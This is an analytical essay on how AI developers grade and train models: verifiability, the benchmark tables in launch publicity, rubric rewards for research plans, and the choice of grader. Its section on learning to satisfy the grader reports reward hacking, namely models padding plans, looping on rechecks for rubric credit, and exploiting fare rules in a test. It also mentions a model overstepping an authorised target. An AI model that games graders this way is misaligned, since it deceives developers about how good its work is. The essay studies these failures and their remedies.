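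The best agreement came from combining a checklist with overall human judgements. The checklist recorded what each essay contained, and the scores people gave 200 essays after reading them in full determined how much those contents counted towards the overall grade. This result is useful for anyone designing a rubric for professional work, although student essays are very different from board memos and GPT-4o is an old model to use as a judge.

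## How developers decide which scores to optimize

A developer that can grade market-entry memos with a model judge and a rubric can also train a model on those grades. Training makes a flaw in the rubric more harmful, because the model learns to write memos that exploit it. Developers publish many scores but say much less about which ones they train for, so outsiders must infer their priorities from the scores developers report, the reasons they give, and the kinds of grades that training can use.

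### The verifier's law

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed the "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Under this law, how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to how easily they can check the result. Wei starts by observing that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes many attempts to solve but is trivial to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to find out whether it is healthy.

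Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are.
- Speed: a grader can check a solution in a few seconds.
- Scale: a grader can check many solutions at the same time.
- Low noise: the grade follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

The break-even question about cargo bikes meets the first four criteria, since a script only has to look for 3,000 in the answer. It fails the last because an answer of 2,999, which is nearly right, scores zero, the same as an answer of 12. Wei notes that averaging right-or-wrong results over many examples makes up for this. The two-page memo fails at least the criteria of speed and agreement.

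These conditions matter for training because reinforcement learning, like a benchmark, needs a task and a grader. In group relative policy optimization, a common method, the model attempts each task several times, and the training program calculates how many standard deviations each attempt's reward is above or below the group's average. If three of eight attempts at the break-even question are right, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each right answer then counts as +1.29 and each wrong one as −0.77, and the program adjusts the model to make the right ones more likely. It repeats this for many tasks at every step, so a slow grader slows training.

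Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has so far solved them. He writes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, but adds that a benchmark that didn't meet them would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because if 95% of popular benchmarks are easy to verify, about 95% of the solved ones will be too, even if ease of verification makes no difference to training. The mechanics of training are a better reason to believe the law than the history of benchmarks. Wei also offers no scale for verifiability, so the word "proportional" in the law is figurative.

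Under the law, the memo can become easier to train on, because people can make a task more verifiable by doing some work in advance. Wei's examples are answer keys for competition mathematics and test cases for code. A rubric can do the same for the memo. Once a lawyer has read the lease and written a criterion about retail sales, a model judge can apply it to a thousand memos.

### The scores OpenAI and Anthropic publish

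OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the company's flagship model of September 2026, has 40 rows of results in nine tables. OpenAI states the grading method for very few of them, so the classification here is based mainly on what the model has to produce for each benchmark. A row counts as checkable if success means matching a stored answer or reference, passing tests, or reaching a state that a program can inspect. It counts as judged if a person or a model applies criteria or compares pieces of work, even if tests determine part of the score. Indexes that combine several benchmarks have their own category, and a row is unclear if its name and description don't show which category it belongs in.

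The second column shows the same rule applied to the ten evaluations in version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, an independent ranking. Artificial Analysis lists these evaluations in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*.

| Grading | GPT-6 Astra launch tables | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 22 | 7 |
| Judged | 3 | 2 |
| Combined index | 2 | 0 |
| Unclear | 13 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 10 |

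The judged rows in OpenAI's tables are HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark that OpenAI graded with GPT-5.4, and two versions of FrontierCode. In the Intelligence Index, they are AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA. OpenAI's unclear rows include six safety tests and several internal tests of design, data science and chemistry. Leaving out the two indexes, the checkable share of OpenAI's rows ranges from 58%, if every unclear row is counted as judged, to 92%, if every unclear row is counted as checkable. Some classifications are debatable, and the ARC-AGI puzzles count three times because they appear in three versions.

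The 40 rows on OpenAI's launch page don't include GDPval, the company's own expert-graded benchmark, and the page doesn't explain why. The score may have been too close to the maximum to be useful, or hours of expert comparisons may have been impractical before a launch. The omission doesn't prove that OpenAI has lost interest in expert-graded evaluation.

The tables give scores for both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 21 of the 22 checkable rows, and the median gain is 14.6 percentage points. Scores on the three judged rows rose by 2.9, 3.9 and 5.8 points. We would expect this difference if training favoured checkable tasks, but there are only three judged rows, and two of them come from one benchmark. Several checkable scores also barely changed, some because they were already near 100%. On FrontierCode, OpenAI instructed Astra to write clean, mergeable code and follow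 the project's conventions, which may have raised its score, though OpenAI says it did not optimize the prompt for the test.

OpenAI claims better judgement for Astra, but mostly in prose. It says Astra is better at making the right call when instructions leave room for interpretation, fills routine gaps from context, and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. It supports this with worked examples and customers' statements. The head of applied research at Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, compares Astra's approach to that of a discerning lawyer. No row in OpenAI's benchmark table clearly measures whether Astra asks the right questions at the right time.

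Some of the safety rows measure restraint. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time with its production safeguards off, and Astra never did. On an internal hallucination test, the error rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. Knowing when to stop is part of judgement, and OpenAI could measure it here because it had defined overstepping in advance.

Anthropic's publicity for Claude Opus 5.5, released later the same month, gives more prominence to open-ended work. The company's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) presents the model as a leader in agentic coding and knowledge work. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* reports a rating of 1,846 on GDPval-AA, against 1,735 for Claude Fable 5.1. On the usual Elo scale, a 111-point lead means winning about 65% of comparisons. Anthropic also describes projects that have no answer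 key. In one, a tester had several models build a game from one prompt, and Opus 5.5 scored highest for graphics and polish.

Anthropic says that small differences on benchmarks no longer reliably reflect differences in real use, and that the gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 is smaller in practice than in their scores, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026). This warning applies to both checkable and judgement-based tests, since Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is checkable (66.4% to 55.8%), and on GDPval-AA. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 also concludes that the model remains far from substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, despite gains in coding, scientific reasoning and long professional tasks.

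### Stated reasons and inferred ones

Developers tend to cite measurement problems when they explain why they dropped a benchmark. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified over faulty tests and leaked answers. According to *Section 6*, hugobowne's summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic left out the MMMU-Pro benchmark because it couldn't resolve concerns that the model had seen the answers in training. These reasons explain which scores the companies trust enough to publish, but not what they reward in training.

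OpenAI says that Astra received targeted training for professional environments, and that it trained the model to pull only the context that matters into a document instead of repeating unnecessary information. Choosing what to leave out of the cargo-bike memo is the same kind of decision, so OpenAI is evidently trying to train some judgement. It doesn't say whether tests, model judges or people supplied the reward, or how much of the training had this aim. Readers can't infer either from the launch tables, because a developer can train heavily on expert grades and still publish mostly checkable scores, which outsiders can reproduce.

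The companies also publish unfavorable scores. In OpenAI's tables, Astra trails Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam (57.2% to 65.0%) and on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index.

### Training on rubrics for research plans

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a project at Meta, reports the most detailed published test of rubric training on open-ended work. The model receives a research goal with its constraints and writes a plan for reaching it. Running the planned experiments would be the ideal check, but slow and expensive, and in medicine possibly unethical.

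The researchers made their training data from published papers. One language model read each paper and extracted a research goal, a rubric and a reference solution. A second model picked the best example from each paper and cut its rubric from 15 criteria to 10. This produced 6,872 training goals in machine learning, and the researchers built similar sets from medical papers and from preprints in eight other subjects. One goal is to find a way to improve the documentation that models use when they operate software tools. Some criteria in its rubric repeat requirements in the goal, such as full automation, while others cover points the goal doesn't state, such as when to stop revising.

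A frozen copy of Qwen3-30B, the model being trained, graded the plans. Only the grader saw the rubric, which made grading a plan easier than writing one. For each criterion, the grader also checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, including whether it was specific, well justified and no more costly than necessary. A criterion counted only if the grader found no violation, and the reward was the share of the ten criteria that counted. Early runs produced much longer plans, so the researchers added a penalty for any plan over 750 words.

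Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals. Three experts compared the plans for each goal, with up to 45 minutes per comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons (±5.3 points) and gave its plans an average score of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's. They also rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan.

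| What the experts compared | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcome | 73.4% |
| Soundness of the investigation | 72.5% |
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility, without needless steps | 36.4% |

The bottom row matters most for measuring judgement. Training taught the model to include more of the right things in a plan, but the experts thought it had become worse at leaving things out. The word limit kept the plans from getting longer, but they still became more complicated. Goel and colleagues suspect that the grader was poor at judging cost and effort, even though this was one of its seven guidelines.

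The experts often disagreed about individual plans. They were unanimous on only 33 of the 100 goals, favouring the trained model on 31 and opposing it on two. If each expert had independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan for every goal, we would expect about 37 unanimous verdicts, 34 for the trained model and three against. The results are therefore much stronger evidence for the overall preference than for the verdict on any one plan.

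Three stronger models, none of them the grader used in training, compared the same pairs of plans. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts' majority on 75.3% of them (kappa 0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro on 73.9% (0.27) and Claude Sonnet 4 on 50.0% (0.08). A majority vote of the three models agreed on 69.2% (0.30). A judge that always picked the trained model's plan would have agreed with about 70% of the experts' individual choices, at a kappa of zero, which makes the 75.3% less impressive.

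The researchers used rubric scores from Claude Sonnet 4, the model whose preferences matched the experts' least, to track progress and decide when to stop training. Grading a plan against criteria is a different task from choosing between two plans, but Sonnet 4 also agreed little with the experts on individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.13 for the trained model's plans. All three models were much stricter than the experts, who tended to mark a criterion as met if the plan addressed it at all.

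Goel and colleagues had no human verdicts for medicine or the preprints, so the evidence that people find the trained model's plans better comes from only one field. Rubric scores also rose for medicine and the preprints, but when model judges compared whole plans using the human experts' guidelines, the results varied by judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the medically trained model's plans 69.1% of the time, GPT-5-Thinking 60.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4 only 28.5%. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only predict how they would turn out.

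Despite these limits, the experiment counts against a strong form of the verifier's law. The researchers trained a model on a task with no single right answer, without paying anyone to grade during training, and experts noticed the improvement.

### Learning to satisfy the grader

Longer training would probably have given a worse result. The training grader's scores kept rising to the end, but Claude Sonnet 4's scores stopped tracking them after about 120 steps. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have wrongly raised the scores from the training grader, the weaker of the two. For cost and effort, the training grader's scores rose while Claude Sonnet 4's fell. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100.

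This danger is hard to detect by testing a judge beforehand. Suppose that half of a model's honest memos are good and that the judge passes only those. One memo in 100 uses a trick, such as citing impressive but irrelevant regulations, which the judge always passes although the memo is worthless. The judge then passes 50.5% of memos when 49.5% are good, an error too small to notice in a benchmark. In a simplified model of training, each round multiplies an approach's share of the memos by its reward relative to the average. The trick receives twice the average reward of an honest attempt, so the odds of a memo using it double every round. After seven rounds, 56% of the memos use the trick. The pass rate has risen to 78%, while the share of good memos has fallen to 22%.

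This example holds the honest attempts fixed, whereas real training also improves them. It still shows why a judge's agreement with experts on today's outputs is weak evidence that they will agree on the outputs training later produces.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of reward hacking in mathematics. An existing training method adds up a solution's scores on a rubric's criteria and uses the total to reward the whole solution. Some criteria reward visible effort, such as rechecking a result. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, a model trained this way repeatedly rewrote and rechecked earlier steps in 48.1% of its solutions, often without finishing.

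To fix this, Xie and colleagues had the judge attach each criterion to a particular step, so that good steps earned credit and bad steps lost it. They also separated the reward for a correct final answer from the rubric's reward, so that a model couldn't make up for a wrong answer by rechecking more. Looping fell to 26.5%, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 3.57 points for the smaller of two models and 2.75 points for the larger.

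The remedy requires a correct answer to tie the reward to. The cargo-bike memo has none, so a developer would need another measure that the model can't inflate. Even in mathematics, a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. In a sample of 1,000 solutions, 18.2% of the steps in those with a correct answer were wrong, and a reward based only on the answer would have reinforced those steps too.

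Other remedies have their own weaknesses. A length limit reduces padding but, as the research plans showed, not complexity. OpenAI adjusts its HealthBench Professional scores for length, which removes an incentive in the evaluation to write longer answers. A stronger judge held back from training can show when to stop training, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger judge to use. A June 2026 paper from the Qwen team, quoted in *The Verification Horizon and the Anchor That Doesn't Move* (2026), concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, and that the checks have to improve with it. That is plausible, but changing the grader also makes progress harder to measure.

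Sometimes it is debatable whether a model has exploited a test. In a customer-service test that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded a passenger's basic economy ticket and then rescheduled the flight under the rules of the new fare. The benchmark marked this as an error because its builders hadn't expected it. Anthropic considers it good problem-solving but concedes that one could call it reward hacking. A good travel agent might do the same, and an airline might object. Deciding which of them is right requires a judgement about the purpose of the fare rules, which the test's stored solution can't provide.

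### The choice of grader

Developers choosing between programs, model judges and experts to score outputs must weigh cost, noise, ease of exploitation and coverage of real use. The balance differs between training and evaluation.

Cost is the clearest difference. If each training step in the research-plan project used 64 goals with eight plans apiece, 100 steps produced 51,200 plans. At 45 minutes per pair of plans, experts would have needed 19,200 hours to grade them, which would cost $1.92 million at $100 an hour. Fifty experts working at once would have taken almost four hours per step and about ten working weeks for the whole run. The 225 hours of expert time at the end would cost $22,500 at the same rate. Any large developer can afford to pay experts to evaluate a finished model, but paying them to grade every training attempt is not practical.

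Random scoring mistakes hinder training less than one might expect, because they average out over thousands of small updates. Goel and colleagues say that imperfect scores are acceptable if they point in the right direction. Consistent mistakes, however, don't average out, and a model can learn to exploit them. Programs make fewer random mistakes than judges do, but gaps in their tests cause consistent ones. Experts are harder to exploit at scale, if only because they grade too few attempts for a model to discover their weaknesses, though polished work can sway them too.

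Coverage is a reason to use expert graders, who can notice a clause in the lease that no criterion mentions. It is also the easiest consideration for a developer to neglect, because a missing criterion doesn't lower any score. A developer who grades with a program at least knows that the memo's recommendation went ungraded, but a rubric total of 90% can give the impression that someone has assessed the whole memo.

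Given these trade-offs, it makes sense for a developer to train on scores from programs and model judges, and to have experts check the model's work occasionally. If most developers do this, a rubric's omissions will affect their models' habits long before an expert sees the models' work.

### Whether the gap is widening

On one reading of this record, developers optimize what they can check, so models improve fastest on checkable tasks and the gap between checkable and open-ended work widens. Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks. OpenAI's tables show larger gains on checkable tasks, which fits that expectation. So does the drop in abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues found after training with verifiable rewards.

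Judges, rubrics and customer demand may instead be closing the gap. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts that people will start to publish documents with a checklist of properties verified by several language models, much as programmers rely on unit tests. He expects the practice to spread to all knowledge work as models get better at verifying correctness. His sample checklist includes factual accuracy and logical consistency, which often have a right answer, but also the novelty of the central idea and readability. The low agreement between judges and experts on research plans suggests that novelty and readability will be much harder to verify.

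Customer demand can lead developers to work on tasks such as writing board memos, but it doesn't give them a reliable way to grade the results. A law firm that pays for a model will notice if its lawyers have to rewrite every draft, and developers advertise to such customers. A customer at the trading firm Jane Street says on OpenAI's page that Astra's code needs less iteration to reach production quality, which is close to what METR's maintainers were judging. But a company may take months to discover that a model's advice was poor, and it can't always tell whether a bad outcome came from the advice or from bad luck.

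Rubric training probably narrows the gap for qualities that an expert can write down in advance. The study of research plans is good evidence of this, since experts saw improvement in soundness as well as in compliance with the stated requirements. The same study found that the model got worse at choices the criteria miss, such as dropping an unnecessary experiment. The gap may therefore narrow for some qualities and widen for others within a single memo. A developer could find out which effect is larger by publishing rubric scores and blind expert verdicts for a series of models trained by the same method. Goel and colleagues collected expert verdicts only once, on the final model.

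They used stronger models to monitor training, and they also point out that the developer of a frontier model would have to use human experts instead. That would bring business to companies that sell expert grading and rubrics. Mercor and the suppliers of GDPx's tasks gain when people believe that existing benchmarks miss judgement and when developers believe that rubrics can teach it. Both beliefs may be correct. But if one supplier's experts write the criteria for both a developer's training and a public benchmark, the model may learn those experts' preferences and score well without doing better work for anyone else. Publishers of such benchmarks could guard against this by disclosing which developers bought training data from the same supplier.
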